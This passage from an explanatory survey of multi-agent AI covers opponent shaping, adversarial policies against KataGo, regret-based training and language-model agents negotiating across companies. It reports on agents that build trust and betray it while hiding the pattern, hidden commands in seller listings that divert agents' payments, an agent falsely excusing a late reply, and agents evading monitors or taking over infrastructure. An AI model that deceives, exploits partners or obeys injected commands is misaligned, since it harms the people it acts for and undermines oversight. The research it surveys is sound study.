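| Garcia Segura and colleagues: Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues: prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper rewarded most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 2.86 | 5.88 |

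In Stag Hunt, what is best for the shaper is also best for its partner, so a selfish shaper helps both. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method left the partner with less than it would have earned from mutual defection. The partner did much better when the researchers changed the shaper's reward to favour mutual cooperation. They also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, but this would have let the partner exploit it by defecting while the shaper cooperated.

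Garcia Segura and colleagues describe the harmful cases as manipulation of another agent's learning for one-sided advantage. Whether an advantage is one-sided depends on which outcome it is compared with. The naive learner in the LOLA experiment lost less with a shaper than with another naive learner, but more than the 1 point per round it would have lost under full cooperation. The partner that earns 0.4 under extortion is better off than under mutual defection but worse off than under a fair arrangement. A company whose agent kept most of the gain could therefore truthfully report that the agent had raised everyone's earnings.

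Brafman and Tennenholtz give an example in which the teacher exploits what the student has not yet learned. Two robots push a block, and each prefers that the other push hard. The teacher pushes gently for a while, so the student learns that pushing hard earns 2 and pushing gently earns 1. The teacher then starts pushing hard as well. The student now earns 3 for pushing hard. It would earn 6 for pushing gently, but it rarely tries this because it learned earlier that pushing gently earns only 1. With good timing, the pair moves the block much further than two learning robots would.

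People can be shaped in this way too. The forum essay *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* discusses experiments by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, who trained agents on a network that imitated human learning and then tested the agents with real people. An agent rewarded for its own gain learned to build trust and betray it, while one rewarded for fairness guided people to more equal outcomes. The first agent sometimes gave up reward to hide the pattern in its behavior, which kept people compliant for longer. The warehouse punishers, by contrast, need their pattern to be visible, because their threat deters only companies that know about it.

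Another company might stop training its agent before release to protect it, but this may not be enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *4 Cooperative Agents* distinguishes such static agents from those that keep learning in deployment, whose learning others can exploit. Weis and colleagues stopped the partner agent's training, but it still adapted through its memory, and the new agent learned to extort it.

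## Go: opponents trained to beat a fixed policy

Companies often stop training an agent before release so that they deploy the same policy they tested. Anyone who can run a copy can then play against it as often as they like and train an opponent to beat it. Unlike a co-player that is merely unfamiliar, such an outsider is chosen because it defeats the insider.

### Why a frozen policy is easier to attack

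*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker's task as a reduced game with the roles swapped. The insider's frozen policy becomes part of the environment, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the outsider's best response. The attacker does not need to know the policy, because it can sample the insider's behaviour in practice games. It can therefore train against its real co-player, whereas the designer had to guess who the insider would face. In rock-paper-scissors, an insider that plays each move with equal probability cannot be exploited this way, but few deployed policies are that safe.

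Gleave and colleagues tested this with simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. They could observe the runner's actions but could not see inside its network.

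The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the new blocker but did worse than before against the ordinary one. The attack therefore worked through what the runner saw. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

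The attack worked less consistently in a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than ordinary opponents won against them.

Retraining the runner against the first blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and the new one won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

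### The attack on KataGo

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

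The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained a new network from scratch on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions and later increasing how much KataGo searched. The new network learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have produced another ordinary Go player. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

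The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it beat only versions with little or no search. A simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers added that rule and trained a second attacker, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The table shows the second attacker's results against KataGo without the rule.

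| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but it is not a practical defence. KataGo already plays much better than the best human professionals at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits it can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

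KataGo badly misjudges whether a large group of stones is safe when the group forms a closed loop. The attacker lures it into building such a group and then captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A rating based on ordinary games would have put the attacker far below KataGo.

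Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the attacker's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponents. People transferred the attack much better. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the professional Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone head start when he became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, in July 2026 (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

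### Defences that stop the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its self-play training so that a small share of games, 0.08% at first, started from positions where the loop attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then extended the attacker's training by about half, after which it won 47% of games against the defended version at 4,096 visits.

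Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they trained the program and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. For the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness by encouraging the network to judge groups by local features.

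| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, 2023 version | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, 2024 version | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
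| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The other attacks are variations on the loop. The differences look slight to a person, and no attack is much harder to defend against than the others.

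The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained with, and the separately trained attacker rarely beat it at 4,096 visits. But the last attacker in the series was trained with only 26% of the computation used in all of the program's training, and the separate one with less than 5%.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them once they were known. Defense is still difficult because the defender has to deal with every possible attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the results, KataGo's developer explains that loops can differ in size, in what they surround, and in how many moves each side needs for a capture, among other things, so the number of combinations is enormous. Such positions are rare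 in self-play, so the network learns little about them. Each attacker tends to settle on one or two of the many weaknesses.

KataGo released its first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in August, according to its training site. They are stronger than the earlier networks, but the site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not measure how well a network resists a trained attacker. The 2024 experiment gives little reason to expect that switching to transformers will remove the flaw by itself, although the transformer in that experiment was a weaker player.

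Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning while an attacker searches for an exploit. The attacker would then have no fixed target. However, the opponent-shaping experiments showed that an outsider can exploit the way an agent learns, so this might replace one weakness with another.

### What self-play scores do not measure

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy that plays against a copy of itself scores 0 on average however badly it plays, because one copy's win is the other's loss. Designers learn more by testing a policy against earlier versions and other programs, but the results apply only to those opponents.

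Self-play training improves a program's average performance over the positions that self-play produces, so it does little to fix weaknesses that rarely show up in those positions. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position arises, and this happens in one self-play game in a million. Fixing the weakness would barely change the program's results in training. But an opponent that can bring about the position in 97% of games will win at least 97% of them.

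An exact equilibrium does give protection. Write V(π, μ) for the insider's average result when it plays π and the outsider plays μ. At an equilibrium (π\*, μ\*), the outsider cannot gain by switching to another policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, the outsider's gain is the insider's loss, so

V(π\*, μ) ≥ V(π\*, μ\*) for every μ

The right-hand side is v, the value of the game, which is the best average result the insider can guarantee (0 in a fair game). An insider that plays π\* therefore averages at least v against any opponent, including one trained for years to beat it.

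A policy's exploitability is how far its worst result falls below that value:

e(π) = v − min_μ V(π, μ)

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker that wins 97.3% of games earns an average of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. If we treat Go as a fair game, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was therefore at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. The true value could be higher, because a better attacker might win more. A failed attack is weaker evidence about exploitability, since the attacker may have searched badly.

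Some idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In one, each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. KataGo's training only approximates such a process, with a finite network and a finite number of games. Gleave and colleagues add that training can stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player but a very different opponent wins easily. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to compute the exact worst case.

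A policy close to equilibrium would be enough for many purposes. If no opponent can gain more than 0.01 against a policy, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in a fair game. But to establish that limit, the designer has to work out how much a best response would earn, which is the same problem the attacker is trying to solve.

The guarantee also requires two players with opposed interests. If two cars meet in a narrow lane, swerving left is an equilibrium policy when both use it, but it gives no protection against a driver who swerves right. When partners share a goal, an attacker can make any policy look bad by ruining the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses this problem. Attacks can also come from a third party. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used neutral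 agents to attack teams in StarCraft II. Retraining one team against three fixed attackers did not converge, and it made the team worse at its normal task.

### Tests in other games

Both Go papers suggest replacing plain self-play with methods that aim more directly at an equilibrium. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly trains a new policy as a best response to a mixture of earlier ones. Another is the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

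*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested PSRO and a related population method, league training, in the fighting game Street Fighter. Both produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but newly trained opponents eventually won more than half their games against every policy tested.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reported more encouraging results for an agent trained to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, with R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash. Opponents trained against a frozen early version of the agent earned about 1.0 units a round, while those trained against later versions earned about 0.25. The agent became harder to exploit as it trained but was still beatable, and 0.25 is again only a lower limit on what an opponent could earn.

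### Choosing opponents and environments by regret

A designer who cannot compute the worst case can still try to find bad cases during training. One way is to look for high regret, as ROTATE did when it created cooking partners. For an environment θ and a co-player μ, regret is

Regret(θ, μ) = V_θ(BR, μ) − V_θ(π, μ)

where BR is the best response to μ in that environment.

*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to opponents and environments together. The paper illustrates why with a small table in which each cell gives the agent's regret.

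| Co-player | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Co-player C has the highest average regret of the co-players, and environment 3 has the highest of the environments. A designer who chose them separately would train the agent on a pair with a regret of 0.4 and miss its worst weakness, which is against co-player A in environment 1, where regret is 0.6. An opponent that charges straight ahead, for instance, might be most dangerous in an open room, and a defensive one in a maze.

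MAESTRO keeps frozen earlier copies of the agent as co-players, each with its own list of environments in which the agent had high regret. It usually picks the co-player with the highest regret on its list, but gives every other co-player a minimum share of the games. It then either trains the agent in an environment from the chosen co-player's list or generates a random new environment and estimates the agent's regret there. If the regret is high enough, it adds the new environment to the list. The agent learns only from environments on the lists.

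The paper proves that if this process reaches equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game that both players can fully observe, the agent plays an equilibrium policy in every environment that training still uses. With partial observability, the guarantee applies to a game in which the co-player knows the environment but the agent does not.

The guarantee holds only if the process converges, and Samvelyan and colleagues leave open when it does. They also have to estimate regret, because the best response is unknown. The proof assumes that each co-player was trained to perform as well as possible against the agent, but the actual co-players are earlier copies of the agent, which need not resemble an opponent that an outsider would train to beat it.

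The researchers tested MAESTRO in LaserTag, where two players hunt each other through a maze, and in a two-car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of existing methods for choosing environments and opponents. In 13 hand-designed mazes and on 21 Formula 1 tracks not used in training, MAESTRO agents had the best average results against agents trained by the other methods. They also beat specialists trained for the same number of updates on only the test maze or track. This is good evidence that varied, well-chosen training helps agents against unfamiliar opponents. But those opponents had trained to play the game well, not to beat a frozen MAESTRO agent, so the tests provide little evidence about exploitability.

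*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also uses regret to look for weaknesses after training. It presents MADRID and applies it to TiZero, an agent trained to play simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. It repeatedly alters stored starting situations and keeps those in which TiZero does much worse than a reference policy would. One of the weaknesses it found involved the offside rule.

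The KataGo attackers each learned one or two ways to win, while MADRID is designed to collect many different failures. A defender could then train against more of these failures at once. However, if the reference policies make the same mistake as TiZero, the measured regret is 0 and MADRID misses the weakness.

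## Language-model agents that work for different companies

KataGo's developer decided how every part of the program would work, but an agent built on a large language model usually has several makers. One company trains the model, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn text into a response. Another company writes the instructions that the model reads before starting work and the scaffolding that gives it memory and tools. The agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it answers to, which may be neither of these companies.

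Write w for the weights, c for the instructions and scaffolding, and h for everything the agent has read and done so far. The agent then chooses action a with probability

π(a | h) = f(a | w, c, h)

Zhou and colleagues call an agent internal if the designer controls its policy π at test time. This definition is clear enough when one party chooses both w and c, but with language-model agents, different parties often choose them.

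### A buyer and a seller on the same model

Suppose a hospital wants 1,000 boxes of gloves and will pay up to $8 a box, while a supplier will accept anything above $5. Each sends an agent to negotiate. Both agents run the same model, rented from the same company.

| Part of the agent | Who chooses it for the buyer's agent | Who chooses it for the seller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model company | Model company |
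| Instructions and scaffolding | Hospital | Supplier |
| Goal in the negotiation | Hospital, as principal | Supplier, as principal |

The model company could train the model so that when two copies bargain, each states its limit and they agree on the price halfway between. If both limits are honest, the price is $6.50 and each side gains $1,500. But each client sets the limit its agent states, so the hospital can write $6 in its agent's instructions instead of $8, which lowers the price to $5.50 and raises the hospital's gain to $2,500. If the supplier also misstates its limit and writes $7, the stated limits no longer overlap. The agents make no deal, and the two companies miss a combined gain of $3,000.

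For the hospital, the seller's agent is therefore external, even though it has the same weights as the hospital's own agent. The hospital's agent is internal, but in a looser sense than a warehouse robot is. The hospital chose its policy as a whole, by picking a model from those on offer and writing the instructions. If the model company replaces the weights with a new version, both agents' policies change without either client doing anything. The seller can also rent the model, guess at the hospital's instructions and rehearse the negotiation as often as it likes, as the attackers did with frozen copies of KataGo.

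Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some evidence about which part matters more. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, without human intervention once trading began. Each agent's instructions came from a short interview with its owner. The employees carried out the deals from one market, where every agent ran the larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers received an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid an average of $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12.

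Asking for aggressive bargaining made no significant difference to prices, once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who requested it. So the weights seem to have mattered more than the instructions. But the evidence about instructions is weaker, because people chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random. Instructions can also set more than bargaining style. For example, changing the hospital's limit from $8 to $6 would matter with any model that obeyed the limit.

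People hardly noticed which model made their deals. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once, 17 preferred the deals Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no preference, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

### Principals and designers

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) classifies sessions by whom the agents answer to. A session is single-principal if every agent is accountable to the same principal. It is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob are engineers on the same team. Alice's agent fixes a bug in the login code while Bob's agent reorganises the same files, and neither engineer can direct the other's agent.

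This overlaps with the distinction between internal and external agents, but it isn't the same.

| | All agents answer to one principal | Agents answer to different principals |
|---|---|---|
| **One designer chooses every policy** | A warehouse operator's own robots | The buyers' and sellers' agents in Project Deal |
| **Different designers choose the policies** | A law firm's drafting and checking agents, bought from two vendors | The hospital's and the supplier's agents |

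The warehouse is single-principal and fully internal, and the glove sale is multi-principal and partially internal. The law firm's agents have one principal, the firm, but neither vendor controls the other's agent. The agents may mark changes to a contract in incompatible ways, but if they disagree about a clause, the firm can decide.

Project Deal is the reverse case, in which one company designed all the agents but their interests conflicted. Anthropic trained the models, wrote the scaffolding and turned the interviews into instructions, so it could have given the agents any shared convention. The seller of a bicycle would still have wanted a higher price than the buyer did. A single designer can prevent misunderstandings, but resolving a conflict of interest requires someone with authority over both sides or a rule that both accept.

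The number of principals can also depend on how far up an organisation one looks. Alice and Bob presumably have a manager who could overrule either of them. Qian and colleagues allow an agent to be accountable indirectly, so the same two agents might count as single-principal if the manager is treated as the principal.

### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested whether language models can work with a partner when nobody has told them how to communicate. Two agents have to find a route, usually seven to nine steps long, through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each gets a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on each move before making it. They have up to 50 turns and can write in any form.

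Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and extracts the agreed route, which a program then checks under many possible coordinate systems. The score is

(a − b)/a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. A pair that wanders away from the goal can score below 0.

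To measure maze-solving without collaboration, the researchers gave each of 32 models the full map, and then both half-maps at once. Half of the models solved the full maze nearly every time, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Almost every model did worse when working with a copy of itself than alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal in only 1% of runs, with an average score of 0.39.

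The conversations suggest why. In one, two Grok-3 agents used coordinates such as (1, 2), which one meant as row then column and the other read as column then row. They didn't notice because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. Stronger models usually began by setting out a coordinate system, sharing their half of the map and asking for the other half. In a sample covering 53 pairings, pairs that did more of this scored higher.

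The table gives average scores for mixed pairs and for each model with a copy of itself.

| Weaker and stronger model | Two copies of the weaker | Weaker model starts | Stronger model starts | Two copies of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini and o3 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1 and Grok-3-mini | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
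| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Hanabi agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but did far worse with unfamiliar partners. Here, mixed pairs mostly scored between the corresponding same-model pairs, and some models did better with a different model than with a copy. Sharing weights made disagreements less common but did not give the agents a common way to describe a maze. Claude Sonnet 4's low score with itself is partly a measurement error, because two copies sometimes split up to explore, which the grading program could not track.

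A mixed pair usually did better when the stronger model spoke first, because the second speaker tended to copy the first one's style. Even o3 became vaguer when GPT-4.1-mini opened the conversation. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest what they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening message or messages and a cheaper one then takes over. A single message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weak models. That message could not have given away the route, because o3 had seen only half the map. The longer two weak agents had talked before o3 joined, the less o3 helped.

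Relay inference is useful in a partially internal environment because a company can use it while controlling only one of the two agents. But that company's agent has to speak first, and the two companies cannot both arrange that.

### Newer tests of the gap

In *The Collaboration Gap*, GPT-5 did almost as well with a copy of itself as it did alone, even in larger mazes, so mazes of this kind are a poor test for the strongest current models. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on a wider set of 32 tasks, including puzzles about routes, relationships and constraints. They subtracted a pair's average score from the score of one agent that had all the information. The difference was smaller for more capable models, but it remained even for the best ones. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs.

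Failed pairs made claims that neither agent's information supported, didn't ask for facts they lacked, didn't combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each of these four faults, which closed an average of 38% of the gap (± 14 percentage points). A deploying company controls its agent's instructions, so it can make this change without retraining. In the experiment, though, both agents had the new instructions, whereas the hospital can add them only to its own agent.

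The advantage of letting the stronger model start did not reappear. When each model was paired with a copy of itself, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 and GPT-5 scored 0.93. Together they scored 0.71 when GPT-5 started and 0.76 when GPT-4.1-nano started. Pairing GPT-4.1-nano with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave almost the same score whichever model started. The advantage in the mazes may therefore depend on the task or on the models.

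Pairs can also fail because an agent does not pass on what it knows. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to help one another in a setting where helping had no downside, but several capable models still withheld information. Small rewards for sharing improved cooperation in those models. Weaker models had a different problem, and giving them an explicit procedure roughly doubled their performance.

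All these experiments prompted trained models without changing their weights. The Concordia contest also left the weights unchanged, and entrants wrote only the scaffolding. In contrast, most of the findings on Hanabi, Overcooked, StarCraft and Go came from reinforcement learning on the game itself. A low score for a prompted pair therefore reflects how a finished model behaves, and is weak evidence about what it could learn from practice with varied partners.

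### Playing with a copy

Meulemans and colleagues argued that an agent can use its own inclinations to predict other agents built from the same base model. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which takes 5 points from the team, or signal with a light bulb, which takes none. Either player can also end the game and earn the team a point or less. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Alice signals, Bob guesses correctly if they use the same code and wrongly if they use opposite ones. If p is the probability that they use the same code, signalling and guessing earns 20p − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only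 if p is above 75%.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat" and did well when paired with itself. GPT-5.2 took "light on" to mean "dog", and in their reasoning both models described their own choice as the natural one. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually made the safe choice of removing the wall.

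The researchers then told each agent that its partner was an identical copy. This should have helped a model with a stable idea of the natural code, but GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also removed the wall less often when they saw a dog. The models relied on a shared code that they did not have, and they didn't reliably check first whether their own choices were stable. A better reasoner could do this, so the result doesn't refute the argument from shared inclinations.

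Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2 did.

Language-model agents can use the meanings of words, which reinforcement learning agents have found hard to do. Several models that wrote their policies as computer code matched A with 1 and C with 2 without agreeing beforehand, because A comes before C and 1 comes before 2. But words can also suggest conflicting conventions. "Cat" comes before "dog" alphabetically, but in German *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so agents from two companies with instructions in different languages could end up with opposite codes. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and a different one had a big red arrow beside it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in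 all six runs.

Hayler and colleagues gave every agent the same written principles against relying on a code or role that could equally well be reversed. Agents from different model companies then consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They helped less when models wrote their policies as code, and they made agents too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played. As with Other-Play in Hanabi, the other company still has to adopt the same method.

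### Markets with agents on both sides

Agents that buy and sell have conflicting interests and may also misunderstand each other. They already negotiate on a large scale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) mentions a single competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and talk to the businesses' agents. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music. An order is worth twice the dishes' usual price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the dishes usually cost $20, paying $18 for an order that meets every requirement leaves the customer $22 better off, but paying $18 for the same dishes at a restaurant without music leaves them $18 worse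 off.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, results were worse but still better than picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many the search returned.

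Every model tested also chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, while third offers seldom succeeded. A seller that knows this can gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. The bias comes with the model, so the agents of many unrelated customers may share it. A customer's company could tell its agent to wait for three offers, or the market could hold offers and deliver them together. Bansal and colleagues did not test either remedy.

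The experiments included dishonest sellers. Some restaurants claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and others hid commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest restaurant. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and the differences between them suggest that the exact rates will soon be out of date. The market was also static, so sellers could not learn from one sale how to exploit a customer's agent in the next, the way the opponent-shaping agents learned to exploit their partners.

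### What an agent can find out about a stranger

An agent would benefit from knowing the policy of an unfamiliar agent it encounters. In practice, it may have to rely on the other agent's identity, a record of that agent's past behavior and a shared protocol.

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can read. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. A reputation registry stores scores from clients. The standard also provides for a third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had launched it on the main networks by May 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and reputation entries on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to mid-May.

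| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

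Of about 173,000 registered agents, only around 12,000 seem to have been usable. Most of the rest were placeholders.

The scores were no better. The registry doesn't define what a score measures, so one client might record the percentage of time a service was running and another might give a mark out of five. A single entry can also distort the average. If ten clients give 90 and one enters 10,000, the average becomes 991. Reviewers seldom have to show that they used the service. Owners aren't allowed to rate their own agents, but they can cheaply open other accounts to do so. Although the patterns of coordination that the researchers flagged don't prove that one person was behind each group, a hospital could not safely choose a glove supplier by these scores.

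Some of these faults can be fixed. Xiong and colleagues propose changes to the standard, and tying each review to a payment would at least make fake reviews more expensive. But even an accurate record covers only past behavior. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity can sell it or link it to a different file, and a company can change an agent's model or instructions while its identity stays the same. Good reviews of an agent's old policy may therefore be weak evidence about its current one. Identity is more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible afterwards than for predicting what an agent will do.

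A shared protocol lets an agent interpret messages from agents it hasn't worked with before. The Model Context Protocol covers how agents use tools, and Agent2Agent covers how they find one another and hand over tasks. Qian and colleagues argue that both assume a single principal, and they designed MPAC for cases where nobody is in charge of all the agents. Under MPAC, Alice's and Bob's agents would each announce which files they intend to change, and a coordinating program would detect any overlap before either began. Each finished change includes a fingerprint of the file as the agent last saw it. If somebody has altered the file since, the coordinator rejects the change and the agent has to start again from the new version. Disputes that the agents cannot settle go to a person.

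In a test where three agents reviewed code, Qian and colleagues cut the total time from 132 seconds to 27. The slower method made the agents take turns with a person in between, so much of the saving came from letting them work at the same time. All the agents ran on Claude, so the test is weak evidence about agents from different companies. A protocol can also stamp a message with the sender's identity and the time, but it cannot establish that the message is true. In Project Deal, which had no fixed protocol, one agent explained a late reply by falsely saying it had been busy moving into a new flat.

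A company also cannot make everyone else adopt its protocol, as Davidson and colleagues point out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, therefore sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

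If the hospital and the glove supplier belonged to the same group, the group could read both agents' instructions and require honest price limits. If they were separate companies trading on a purchasing platform, the hospital could not see the supplier's instructions, but the platform could verify identities, keep records that both sides accept and expel a supplier that cheats. On the open internet, the hospital could still limit what its own agent spends and whom it deals with, but it could do little about the supplier's agent except refuse to trade.

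The risks that Reid and colleagues describe also grow as agents operate further from the organisation that deploys them. Agents may exchange hidden messages that monitors miss, gradually develop a shorthand that people cannot understand, or act faster than anyone can review. In open environments, populations of agents might copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk but do not estimate how likely it is, and no existing organisation is responsible for some of the risks.
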